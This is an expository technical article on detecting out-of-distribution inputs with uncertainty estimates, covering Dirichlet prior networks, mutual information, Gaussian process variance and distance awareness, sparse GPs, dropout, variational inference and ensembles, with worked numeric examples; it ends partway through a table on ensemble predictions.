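# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs with Distributional Uncertainty: Distance-Aware and Output-Level Methods in Bayesian Deep Networks

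## Unfamiliar inputs and the kinds of uncertainty

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model is unlike the data the model learned from. Neural networks need it because they return an answer for any input of the right shape. In *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained a network on magnetic resonance scans of healthy brains from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network labels each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as grey matter, white matter or cerebrospinal fluid. They then ran it on scans of 285 patients with gliomas, a kind of brain tumour. The network has no label for tumours, and its three output probabilities sum to one at every voxel, so even in the middle of a tumour it divides all the probability among the healthy labels and may give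 one of them high confidence.

Low confidence is not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar input, because it also occurs in healthy scans. A voxel on the border between grey and white matter contains some of each, so an even split between the two labels is correct. A doctor can accept that split, but any answer inside the tumour is worthless. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of uncertainty that rises for unfamiliar inputs but not for ambiguous ones. Bayesian deep learning, which puts probability distributions over a network's weights or over the functions it computes, offers several candidates.

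### What counts as out-of-distribution

An OOD input is one that is improbable under the distribution p(x) of the training inputs, or that lies outside the support of p(x), the region where p(x) is nonzero. Inputs that p(x) could plausibly have produced are in-distribution. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use this definition but argue that no universal mathematical definition exists and that every attempt at a precise one has problems.

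Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those outside the support of the training distribution would include too many inputs. Natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A little sensor noise pushes a photograph off that surface, and hardly anyone wants a detector that rejects every slightly grainy photograph.

Popescu and colleagues use a density threshold, treating x as an outlier if p(x) ≤ ξ, where ξ has to be chosen. Because p(x) is unknown, a detector has to rely on an estimate, and D'Angelo and Henning warn that a density threshold can admit samples from regions of zero probability.

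One possible fix is to use the typical set from information theory, the region where nearly all random draws land. In high dimensions this region can exclude the point of highest density. For example, a Gaussian's density is highest at its centre, but in a thousand dimensions almost all draws fall in a thin shell far from it. However, a typicality test assesses a set of inputs together, which makes it a poor fit for a hospital that needs to assess a single scan.

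Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by training on one dataset, testing on another, and counting everything in the second as OOD. The test is harder when the two datasets are more similar. Inputs that resemble the training data are usually called *near* OOD, and those that plainly do not are called *far* OOD. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, measured this effect with a network trained on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random OOD input a higher score than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance. Using the entropy of the network's output as the score, they got an AUROC of 0.995 against photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), 0.989 against digits from street signs (SVHN) and 0.929 against another collection of handwritten digits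 (SEMEION).

The SEMEION digits differ from MNIST digits mainly in having no blank margin. A digit classifier may well classify them correctly, so whether a detector should reject them depends on the detector's purpose. Likewise, a medical scan can be unfamiliar without showing disease. Popescu and colleagues give the example of a network trained on one type of magnetic resonance image and then given another, in which tissue brightness is almost inverted.

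### Aleatoric, epistemic and distributional uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or class overlap in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. The border voxel and a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 both have it. It is defined only where data occur. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x, equals p(x, y)/p(x), which is undefined where p(x) is zero. For example, a photograph of a shoe never occurs among handwritten digits, so it has no true probability of being a 7.

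*Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. Many settings of a network's weights fit ten scans equally well, but far fewer fit ten thousand, so more data can reduce this uncertainty.

*Distributional* uncertainty arises when an input is unlike the training data. Malinin and Gales call it an "unknown-unknown", in contrast to the "known-unknown" of a familiar input that is hard to classify.

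The usual Bayesian formula for a prediction has room for only two of these. Write θ for the weights, D for the training data, x for the new input and y for its class:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The factor P(y | x, θ) carries the aleatoric part and p(θ | D) the epistemic part. Distributional uncertainty can show up only indirectly, if weight settings that agree on the training data happen to disagree on the strange input. Malinin and Gales thought this hard to guarantee in networks with tens of millions of weights, since it depends on the choice of prior and on the approximations that make the computation feasible. So they gave distributional uncertainty a term of its own. Between the weights and the label they placed a latent (unobserved) variable μ, a vector of class probabilities. A standard classifier outputs one such vector. Theirs outputs a distribution over all the vectors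 it might have been:

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

The new middle factor, p(μ | x, θ), represents distributional uncertainty. With three classes, every possible μ is a point in a triangle, with certain predictions at the corners and the even split in the centre. The distribution should concentrate at one corner for a clear-cut input, and just as tightly at the centre for an ambiguous one. For an OOD input, it should be spread evenly over the whole triangle.

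Integrating over μ gives back the first formula and throws this information away, because an average at the centre of the triangle may come from a tight cluster or from a flat spread. The mutual information between y and μ recovers the difference:

I[y, μ | x, D] = H[ E[P(y | μ)] ] − E[ H[P(y | μ)] ]

Here E is the average over the distribution of μ, and H is the entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The distributional uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is the aleatoric part. If all the individual predictions are the same, the two terms cancel.

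The formula also works with θ in place of μ. The predictions then come from different samples of the weights, or from the networks in an ensemble, and Malinin and Gales interpret the result as a measure of model uncertainty that implicitly captures some distributional uncertainty.

In their experiments, though, they replaced p(θ | D) with a single setting of the weights, which removes the epistemic term. A referee, in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), asked why the paper then discusses model uncertainty, and complained of several confusing terms for what seemed to be the same thing. The criticism is fair to the experiments but doesn't invalidate the decomposition.

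### A worked example with three classes

The Dirichlet distribution is a convenient choice for p(μ | x, θ). It has one positive parameter αₖ per class. Its mean is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger α₀ makes it sharper. Malinin and Gales trained a network to output the αₖ directly, using stand-in OOD examples during training. Both terms of the mutual information then have exact formulas. The average entropy of the individual predictions is

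E[ H[P(y | μ)] ] = Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function. For whole-number parameters the bracket is just the sum 1/(αₖ + 1) + … + 1/α₀, so a small case needs only pencil and paper.

Dir(1, 1, 1) is the flat distribution over the triangle. Its mean is 1/3 for each class, and the entropy of that mean is ln 3, or about 1.099 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). The bracketed term is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833 for every class, so the average entropy is also 0.833 and the mutual information is about 0.265.

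Dir(100, 100, 100) is tightly clustered at the centre. The mean is again 1/3 for each class and the entropy is again 1.099, but the bracket is now 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/300, or about 1.095, so the mutual information is only about 0.003. The table adds a clear-cut input for comparison.

| Distribution over μ | Kind of input | Averaged prediction | Its entropy | Average entropy of individual predictions | Mutual information |
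|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(100, 1, 1) | clear-cut | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.1101 | 0.1018 | 0.0083 |
| Dir(100, 100, 100) | ambiguous | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.0986 | 1.0953 | 0.0033 |
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | unfamiliar | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.0986 | 0.8333 | 0.2653 |

The ambiguous input and the unfamiliar input have the same averaged prediction. Entropy and the probability of the top class depend only on that prediction, so they are the same for both inputs, and no threshold on either score can separate the two. Mutual information, however, differs between the inputs by a factor of about eighty.

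MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, so they barely test whether a detector can tell ambiguous inputs from OOD ones. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary digits with digits that have several plausible labels, and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as the OOD data. An earlier version of their paper, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), reports an AUROC of around 0.84 for softmax entropy (the entropy of a single network's output probabilities) with each of three architectures. The entropies of the clothes and the ambiguous digits overlap heavily. Mukhoti and colleagues also found that two networks trained on the same data can assign the same OOD input high entropy in one case and low entropy in the other, so a detector based on entropy can miss an OOD input.

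Mutual information can also fail to detect OOD inputs. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to the MNIST training and test images and used handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection as the OOD set. With the noise, the AUROC of a standard network's entropy fell from 0.988 to 0.584. Mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off, fell from 0.993 to 0.791. For their own Dirichlet network, mutual information scored 0.223, well below chance, so it tended to rank OOD inputs as less uncertain than in-distribution ones. The differential entropy of the Dirichlet, which directly measures how widely the density over μ spreads (−0.69 for Dir(1, 1, 1) and −4.52 for Dir(100, 100, 100)), still scored 0.998. The comparison somewhat favors the Dirichlet network, since the others saw no OOD examples in training. Still, a correct formula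 for distributional uncertainty is of little use if the trained network predicts a density with the wrong spread.

### The dispute over "epistemic"

Authors disagree about what to call the uncertainty that the flat Dirichlet expresses. In 2018, Malinin and Gales acknowledged that the Bayesian framework counts it as part of model uncertainty, but proposed treating it separately. Their follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), used the term "knowledge uncertainty" and gave "epistemic" and "distributional" as other names for it. Most authors call it epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as high for a new input and lower once that input is added to the training set.

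Popescu and colleagues reject this usage. They reason that epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data can reduce, but that more data come from the same source as the training data and fall in the same region. A thousand extra healthy scans, for example, contain no information about tumours. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore shrink only inside the region of the training data. They conclude that outside it, epistemic uncertainty should be zero and only distributional uncertainty should grow. They assume a *distance-aware* model, whose uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data, and they exempt methods that train on OOD samples. By this standard, disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks, is a flawed score because it combines epistemic and distributional uncertainty.

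The step from "cannot shrink" to "is zero" looks weak. If healthy scans cannot reduce the uncertainty about tumours, that uncertainty is irreducible by this route but still present. Popescu and colleagues have in effect reclassified it. D'Angelo and Henning start from much the same observation, that a model's disagreement outside the support of p(x) may persist even with infinite data, but conclude only that "epistemic" is a questionable name for it, which they keep for lack of a better one.

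The disagreement is largely about which extra data count when deciding whether uncertainty is reducible. More samples from the training distribution do not reduce the uncertainty about the tumour, but adding the tumour scan itself, with a label, does, and this is the test Mukhoti and colleagues apply. Both sides want a detector's score to rise on the tumour. The choice of terms matters mainly when comparing papers, because Popescu and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" in a sense where vanishing far from the data is desirable, while in the sense everyone else uses it is a defect.

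From here on, *distributional* uncertainty means the part of the uncertainty that arises because the input is unlike the training data, even where the cited authors call it epistemic. *Epistemic* uncertainty means uncertainty about which model is right, and we do not assume that it vanishes anywhere.

### How to score a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input as OOD if the score passes a threshold. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged inputs that are OOD) against recall (the share of OOD inputs caught). Unlike AUROC, it changes with the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of in-distribution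 inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs.

These definitions count OOD inputs as the positive class. Many papers do the reverse, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, and some don't specify which class is positive. The choice changes AUPR and the false positive rate, so two papers can report different quantities under the same name.

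AUROC can also overstate how well a detector works at a fixed threshold, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector based on the network's top softmax probability, with a network trained on CIFAR-10. They fixed the threshold so that ODIN wrongly flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of object photographs, and 50.9% of the SVHN street-sign digits. Its AUROC on the digits was still 0.899.

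For scans, the task is to locate abnormal tissue, and the usual score is the Dice overlap. If A is the set of flagged voxels and B the set that experts labelled as tumour, Dice is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Dice also needs a threshold, to decide which voxels to flag. For a false positive rate of 5%, Popescu and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the uncertainty on held-out healthy brains and applied that value to the tumour scans. They chose the threshold without tumour data, as would be the case in a hospital.

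Expected calibration error measures how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The 2021 version of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* uses it to judge aleatoric uncertainty. Good calibration on familiar data is little evidence that a network will handle unfamiliar data well. The paper's networks captured the ambiguity in Dirty-MNIST well by this measure but still confused ambiguous digits with clothes.

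### Three families of method

Output-level methods compute a score from the predicted probabilities, or from their spread over several predictions, without measuring distances inside the network. Last-layer methods measure how far the input's features, the vector that the last hidden layer produces for it, lie from those of the training data. Layer-by-layer methods carry distances, and the uncertainty that grows with them, through every hidden layer to the output.

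## How a Gaussian process turns distance into uncertainty

Many distance-based methods take their uncertainty from a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. GP regression starts from a large family of curves and gives most of the weight to those that fit the data, whereas ordinary regression fits a single curve. The uncertainty at an input is how much the heavily weighted curves differ there.

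### Prior, kernel and posterior

The defining property of a GP is that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel fix that distribution. The mean is usually set to zero everywhere before any data arrive. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), so it states how strongly the outputs at two inputs go together. A common choice is the squared exponential or radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

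k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

The kernel k(x, x') depends only on the distance between the two inputs. Its value is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale l, and 0.01 at three lengthscales. Curves drawn from this prior are smooth, and their values at inputs several lengthscales apart are almost independent. Since k(x, x) = 1, the prior variance is 1 at every input.

Now suppose we learn the value of f at one training input x₁, without noise. If two Gaussian variables have variance 1 and correlation k, knowing one of them leaves the other with variance 1 − k². The variance of f at a new input x* is therefore 1 − k(x*, x₁)², which is zero at x₁ and almost 1 a few lengthscales away. With n training inputs the same rule takes a matrix form:

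mean(x*) = k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

var(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k*

These are the posterior mean and variance, where K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k* is the vector of kernel values between x* and each training input, y holds the observed outputs and s² is the noise variance. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the data. Far from the data, every entry of k* is close to zero, so the variance is close to its prior value and the mean is close to zero.

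The outputs y do not appear in the formula for the variance. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026), a paper on choosing where to sample an unknown function, uses this fact to bound the variance from the sample locations alone. The outputs still affect the variance indirectly, because practitioners usually fit the lengthscale to them.

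### An example with two training points

Take training inputs at −1 and +1, a lengthscale of 1 and no noise. The kernel value between the two training inputs is e⁻², or about 0.135. At x* = 0 both entries of k* are e^(−1/2), or about 0.607, and the formula gives

var(0) = 1 − 2e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.35

The variance is 0 at both training inputs, 0.63 at 2 and 0.98 at 3. If the observed outputs were −1 and +1, the posterior mean at 3 would be 0.16, most of the way back to zero.

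These numbers depend heavily on the lengthscale. With l = 3 the variance at 3 is only 0.21, and with l = 0.5 even the midpoint between the two training inputs has a variance of 0.96. If the labels change slowly across the input space, a lengthscale fitted to them will be long, and inputs well outside the data will have low variance. The same problem can occur in a single dimension when the kernel has a separate lengthscale for each input dimension, as in the version Popescu and colleagues use. A dimension that does not help to predict the labels tends to get a very long lengthscale, so the variance barely rises for an input that is unusual only in that dimension.

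### The analogy to density estimation

D'Angelo and Henning explain the behaviour of the RBF kernel by rewriting the variance as

var(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x*) k(x*, xᵢ)

where the weight βᵢ(x*) is the i-th entry of (K + s²I)⁻¹k*. The sum resembles kernel density estimation, which approximates p(x) by placing a small Gaussian bump on every training point and averaging the bumps. The first term is constant for an RBF kernel. So the variance is, loosely, a constant minus p(x), which is what a detector needs if OOD inputs are those with low p(x).

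The weights make the analogy loose. Suppose a thousand training inputs sit at −1 and one sits at +1. A density estimate would be about a thousand times higher at −1, but a GP without noise has zero variance at both. With a noise variance of 0.1, and ignoring the influence of each location on the other, the GP's variance is about 0.0001 at −1 and 0.09 at +1. Both are small next to the prior variance of 1. The GP's variance therefore depends much more on whether a region contains data than on how much it contains, so one stray training point can make the inputs around it look in-distribution.

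D'Angelo and Henning also state that the weights are never negative, but in the two-point example, the weight on the training input at −1 is about −0.018 when x* = 3. The error is harmless here because this weight multiplies a tiny kernel value, but the negative weight confirms that the sum is not a true density estimate.

The argument also needs a kernel that is constant at zero distance and keeps falling as distance grows. Translation invariance, meaning that the kernel depends only on the difference between inputs, is not enough, although Popescu and colleagues write that GPs with any such kernel are clearly distance-aware. A periodic kernel is translation-invariant, but its variance returns to zero one full period away from each training point, however long the period is. D'Angelo and Henning show a GP with a periodic kernel whose uncertainty does not follow p(x), and the kernels induced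 by many common neural networks do not fit the analogy either.

The variance formula holds for regression with Gaussian noise. In classification the posterior is not Gaussian, and D'Angelo and Henning caution that the analogy does not carry over directly, although they saw similar behaviour in small classification experiments.

### Why a classifier needs to know whether an input is familiar

A separate argument for tracking distance comes from decision theory. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) considers a chatbot trained on questions about the weather, whose users can type anything. The training data contain no information about the right label for messages on other topics, and often no right label exists. What should the model predict for these messages?

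The answer depends on the loss. Liu and colleagues use strictly proper scoring rules, whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. An example is the Brier score, the sum over classes of (pₖ − 1[y = k])², where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and 1[y = k] is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. Expected calibration error is unsuitable because a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated.

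Even unlimited data from the training domain can't control this loss outside it. They therefore minimise the worst case:

min over p of max over p* of S(p, p*)

S is the expected loss over all inputs, p is the model's prediction, and p* is the true distribution of labels. The distribution p* must match the data inside the training domain but can be anything outside it. This can be described as a game in which nature picks the p* that maximizes S.

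Suppose there are three classes and the input is outside the domain. A prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.0006 if the first class is right and 1.94 if it is wrong, and nature will make it wrong. An even split scores 0.67 whatever the true class is. Any uneven prediction gives some class less than 1/3, and nature can choose that class, so no prediction has a better worst case than the even split. With K classes the full solution is

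p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(in) + (1/K) · P(out)

where p_in is the prediction learned from the data, and P(in) and P(out) are the probabilities that the input comes from inside and outside the training domain. The model should use what it has learned on familiar inputs and predict a uniform distribution on the rest. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a broad family of scores that includes the log score.

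The worst case may be too pessimistic. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an extended version of the work, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note that the result assumes that nature acts as an adversary and that the classes have distinct meanings. If a model has learned the class "truck" and the input is a pickup truck, favouring "truck" is sensible.

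A uniform prediction alone cannot identify an out-of-distribution input, because a familiar but ambiguous input should get one too. A GP classifier can distinguish the two by the variance of its logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). It puts a GP on each class's logit, so the variance is large far from the data, where the logits return to the prior, and small on a familiar ambiguous input.

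Liu and colleagues conclude that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty estimates. The proof establishes that a model needs P(in). The claim that the model must obtain P(in) from distances rests on a further assumption, that the training domain consists of the inputs close to the training data under some suitable metric. That assumption is plausible if the metric reflects meaning, such as how similar two sentences are in sense, and much less plausible if it compares raw pixels.

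### The definition of distance awareness and its flaw

Liu and colleagues (in 2020) call a predictive distribution distance-aware if it has some summary u(x), such as its variance or entropy, for which

u(x) = v(d(x)), with d(x) = E ‖x − x′‖²

The expectation is over inputs x′ from the training domain, and v is monotonic. So the uncertainty should depend only on the mean squared distance to the training data, and should change in only one direction as that distance grows. The paper's standard example of a model with this property is a GP with an RBF kernel.

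The two-point example shows that it does not have the property as written. The check that follows is an original calculation and does not come from any of the papers. With training inputs at −1 and +1, the mean squared distance is

d(x) = [(x − 1)² + (x + 1)²] / 2 = x² + 1

Here d is 1 at the midpoint and 2 at the training points. As d rises from 1 to 2, the GP's variance falls from 0.35 to 0, and as d rises further, the variance climbs towards 1, so the variance cannot be written as v(d) with a monotonic v.

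For any dataset with mean m, E ‖x − x′‖² equals ‖x − m‖² plus a constant, the total variance of the data. The 2020 definition therefore measures distance from the centre of the data, whether or not any data lie there. D'Angelo and Henning use a toy dataset of two concentric rings and count the empty middle as OOD, but the 2020 definition assigns the smallest distance to the point at the centre of that region.

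The 2022 version drops the square and uses the mean distance, but the GP still doesn't satisfy the definition. In the example, the mean distance is (|x − 1| + |x + 1|)/2, which is 1 everywhere between the two training points, while the GP's variance ranges from 0 to 0.35 there. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) repeats the 2020 definition and gives a proof that its method satisfies it under certain conditions. If the definition is read literally, with v increasing, satisfying it would be undesirable because the model would be least uncertain at the mean of the data.

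*Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) replaces the average with the distance to the nearest training point, and *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) also uses that distance. This is a clear improvement because the distance is now zero at every training point, but it still doesn't describe the GP exactly.

| Input | GP variance | Mean squared distance (2020) | Mean distance (2022) | Distance to nearest training point (2025) |
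|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 or +1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The inputs 0 and 2 are both at distance 1 from the nearest training point, but the variance at 2 is almost twice as high. This is because the GP can interpolate between data on both sides of 0 but has to extrapolate from one side to reach 2.

A weaker statement does hold, and it is probably what the definition was after. Adding training points never raises the posterior variance, a property that *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) uses to derive bounds. So the variance given all the data is at most the variance given the nearest point alone. For a noise-free GP with an RBF kernel and a distance r to the nearest training point, this means

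var(x) ≤ 1 − exp(−r²/l²)

At r = 1 the upper bound on the variance is 0.632, just above the variance at 2 and well above the variance at 0. The variance is zero at the training points, stays below an upper bound that rises with the distance to the nearest training point, and approaches the prior variance as that distance becomes large. A detector can use these properties even though the variance is not a monotonic function of any of the three distances in the table.

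The gap between the upper bound and the actual variance depends on how well the rest of the data surround the input. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) reviews bounds based on the *fill distance*, which measures how densely the training inputs cover the region around the new input. *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (2019) instead counts the training inputs within a given radius of the new input. Neither quantity gives the exact variance, and approximations that use only an input's nearest neighbours can be very inaccurate. In the test problem of *Posterior Covariance Structures in Gaussian Processes* (2024), even neighbourhoods containing up to 60% of the training points gave a variance of the wrong shape and size.

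Without noise, the posterior variance at x* is exactly the smallest expected squared error that any weighted sum of the training outputs can achieve when predicting f(x*). So x* is far from the data, in the GP's sense, if all the training outputs together help little in predicting f(x*).

This matters for theoretical claims, because a proof that a model is "distance-aware" is useful only if the definition uses a suitable distance. It doesn't affect experiments that use the GP's variance as a score, since they never compute d(x).

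### Sparse Gaussian processes

An exact GP has to invert the n × n matrix K, which takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². Doubling the data makes the inversion take eight times as long. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the matrix has 3.6 billion entries, which take up about 29 gigabytes in double precision.

A sparse GP replaces the n training points with a much smaller number M of *inducing points*, which are locations Z in the input space with function values U. It assumes that once U is known, the training data give no further information about f at a new input. The computation then requires inverting only an M × M matrix.

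Popescu and colleagues use a variational version in which the values U have a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance S. Training adjusts Z, m, S and the kernel's parameters to maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the data. For regression, this bound rises as the fit improves, and falls as the distribution over U moves away from the prior or as the predictive variance at the training inputs grows.

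Write K_uu for the kernel matrix of the inducing points, K_fu for the kernel values between the new input and the inducing points, K_uf for the transpose of K_fu, and K_ff for the prior variance at the new input. The predictive variance is the sum of two parts:

non-parametric part: K_ff − K_fu K_uu⁻¹ K_uf

part from the inducing values: K_fu K_uu⁻¹ S K_uu⁻¹ K_uf

The non-parametric part has the same form as the variance of a noise-free GP whose training inputs are the inducing points. It would remain even if we knew the function's values at those points. The other part comes from uncertainty about those values.

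Suppose the inducing points in the earlier example are at the training inputs −1 and +1, and that label noise leaves the values in U uncorrelated, each with a variance of 0.1.

| Input | Non-parametric part | Part from inducing values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The two parts move in opposite directions. Popescu and colleagues use only the non-parametric part as distributional uncertainty and call the other part within-data uncertainty. They do this because very noisy labels can make the total variance high even in a familiar region. The noise keeps the inducing values there uncertain, but the non-parametric part stays low because the inputs are not unusual.

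Far from the data, the covariance K_fu between the function values and the inducing values goes to zero, so the part of the uncertainty that comes from the inducing values vanishes. This fits the view that epistemic uncertainty should be zero there.

Popescu and colleagues score inputs by the differential entropy of a Gaussian with the non-parametric variance. For a single output, this entropy is ½ ln(2πv) + ½, where v is the variance. It increases with v, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the variance and gives the same AUROC.

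The non-parametric variance depends on distance from the inducing points, which may not be where the data are. If the example had a single inducing point at 0, this variance would be zero in the gap between the training inputs and 0.63 at the training inputs themselves. The training objective penalises the sum of the non-parametric variances over the training inputs, divided by twice the noise variance, which encourages inducing points that cover the data. But it has no term for the variance away from the training inputs, so it doesn't directly penalise an inducing point in an empty region.

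### Saturation and high-dimensional inputs

The variance cannot exceed the prior variance. In the two-point example, it is 0.9999 at an input of 4 and stays between that and 1 for every input further out. This matters little for a detector with a single threshold, which flags all of these inputs, but the score can't rank them by how unfamiliar they are. Saturation is more serious if it also happens on ordinary test inputs, as it easily does in high dimensions.

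The squared distance between two random points from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions averages 2d. If MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, were distributed this way, a lengthscale of 1 would give a typical kernel value of e⁻⁷⁸⁴, so every new input would have the full prior variance, whether or not it resembled the training data. A lengthscale of 28, the square root of 784, raises the typical kernel value to 0.37. But the squared distances vary by only about 5% around their average, so near and far points are hard to tell apart. The problem is less severe for real images because they lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

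D'Angelo and Henning tested GPs with RBF and other kernels on MNIST images. They split the ten digits into five pairs, trained on 1,000 images from each pair, and treated the choice between the two digits as regression with targets −1 and +1 so that the posterior would be exact. RBF-like kernels had the highest accuracy but were not especially good at detecting OOD images. A short lengthscale left some test images of the two training digits outside the region of low uncertainty, while a long one put some OOD images inside it. No lengthscale in between separated the two groups, because some OOD images were closer in pixel distance to the training images than some of the test images were.

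More data would help with the first failure, since 1,000 images cover very little of a 784-dimensional space. The second failure comes from the metric. A digit shifted sideways by a few pixels can be far from the original in Euclidean distance, even though it is still the same digit. In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues likewise argue that GPs generalise poorly on high-dimensional data because common kernels cannot adapt to the simpler structure underlying the raw inputs. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that an RBF kernel might overcome the problem if it used a metric that measures similarity between images instead of between pixels.

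## Uncertainty read from the outputs alone

A Gaussian process needs a good distance metric, and distance between raw pixels is a poor one for images. Output-level methods avoid this problem because they use only a network's predictions, and most work with the existing architecture.

### One prediction or many

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*. An optimiser trains the network in the usual way, adjusting the weights to raise the log probability of the correct labels. At test time, one pass through the network produces a logit fₖ for each class, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The detector flags the input as out-of-distribution if the largest pₖ is low. The score requires almost no computation beyond the prediction.

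A single prediction doesn't show how much it would change if the weights were slightly different. In *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) took an image classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and sampled many versions of its last layer by continuing training with added noise. For a picture of a chimpanzee, the versions gave the correct class a probability of 0.9999 with hardly any variation. For a picture of a seal, they gave the wrong class, "worm", an average probability of 0.90, but the individual values varied much more. The spread therefore adds information to the average, although the seal is an ordinary misclassification and not an OOD input, since seals are a CIFAR-100 class.

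*Monte Carlo dropout* obtains such a spread from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Practitioners normally disable it for testing, but this method keeps it on. The detector runs each input through the network n times, with different units off each time, averages the n probability vectors and measures how much they differ. The method stores only one network, but each prediction takes n passes. Brosse and colleagues reduced the time by restricting dropout to the last layer, so that the network computes the features once and repeats only that layer n times. They found limited value in adding randomness to more layers.

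*Mean-field variational inference* (MFVI) puts a distribution over the weights. The exact posterior is out of reach for a large network, so MFVI replaces it with a distribution q in which every weight has its own Gaussian, independent of all the others. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximise

Σₙ E_q[ ln p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term rises as weights drawn from q fit the data better. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for moving away from the prior. At test time the detector draws several sets of weights from q and makes one pass with each. Because of the independence assumption, q needs only two million parameters for a network with a million weights, whereas a full covariance matrix would have about 500 billion distinct entries.

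A *deep ensemble* is a set of M networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The detector runs the input through all of them and compares the M predictions. Training time, memory and prediction time rise by a factor of M. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers view an ensemble as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, although it involves no explicit posterior. It also lists variants, such as batch ensembles and packed ensembles, that produce the M predictions within a single model, using fewer resources and giving comparable uncertainty estimates.

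### A three-member ensemble by hand

The usual score for a set of predictions is mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. The table applies it to made-up predictions from three members over three classes.

| Case | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
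| All give an even split | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |
| Confident disagreement | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 1.099 | 0.112 | 0.987 |
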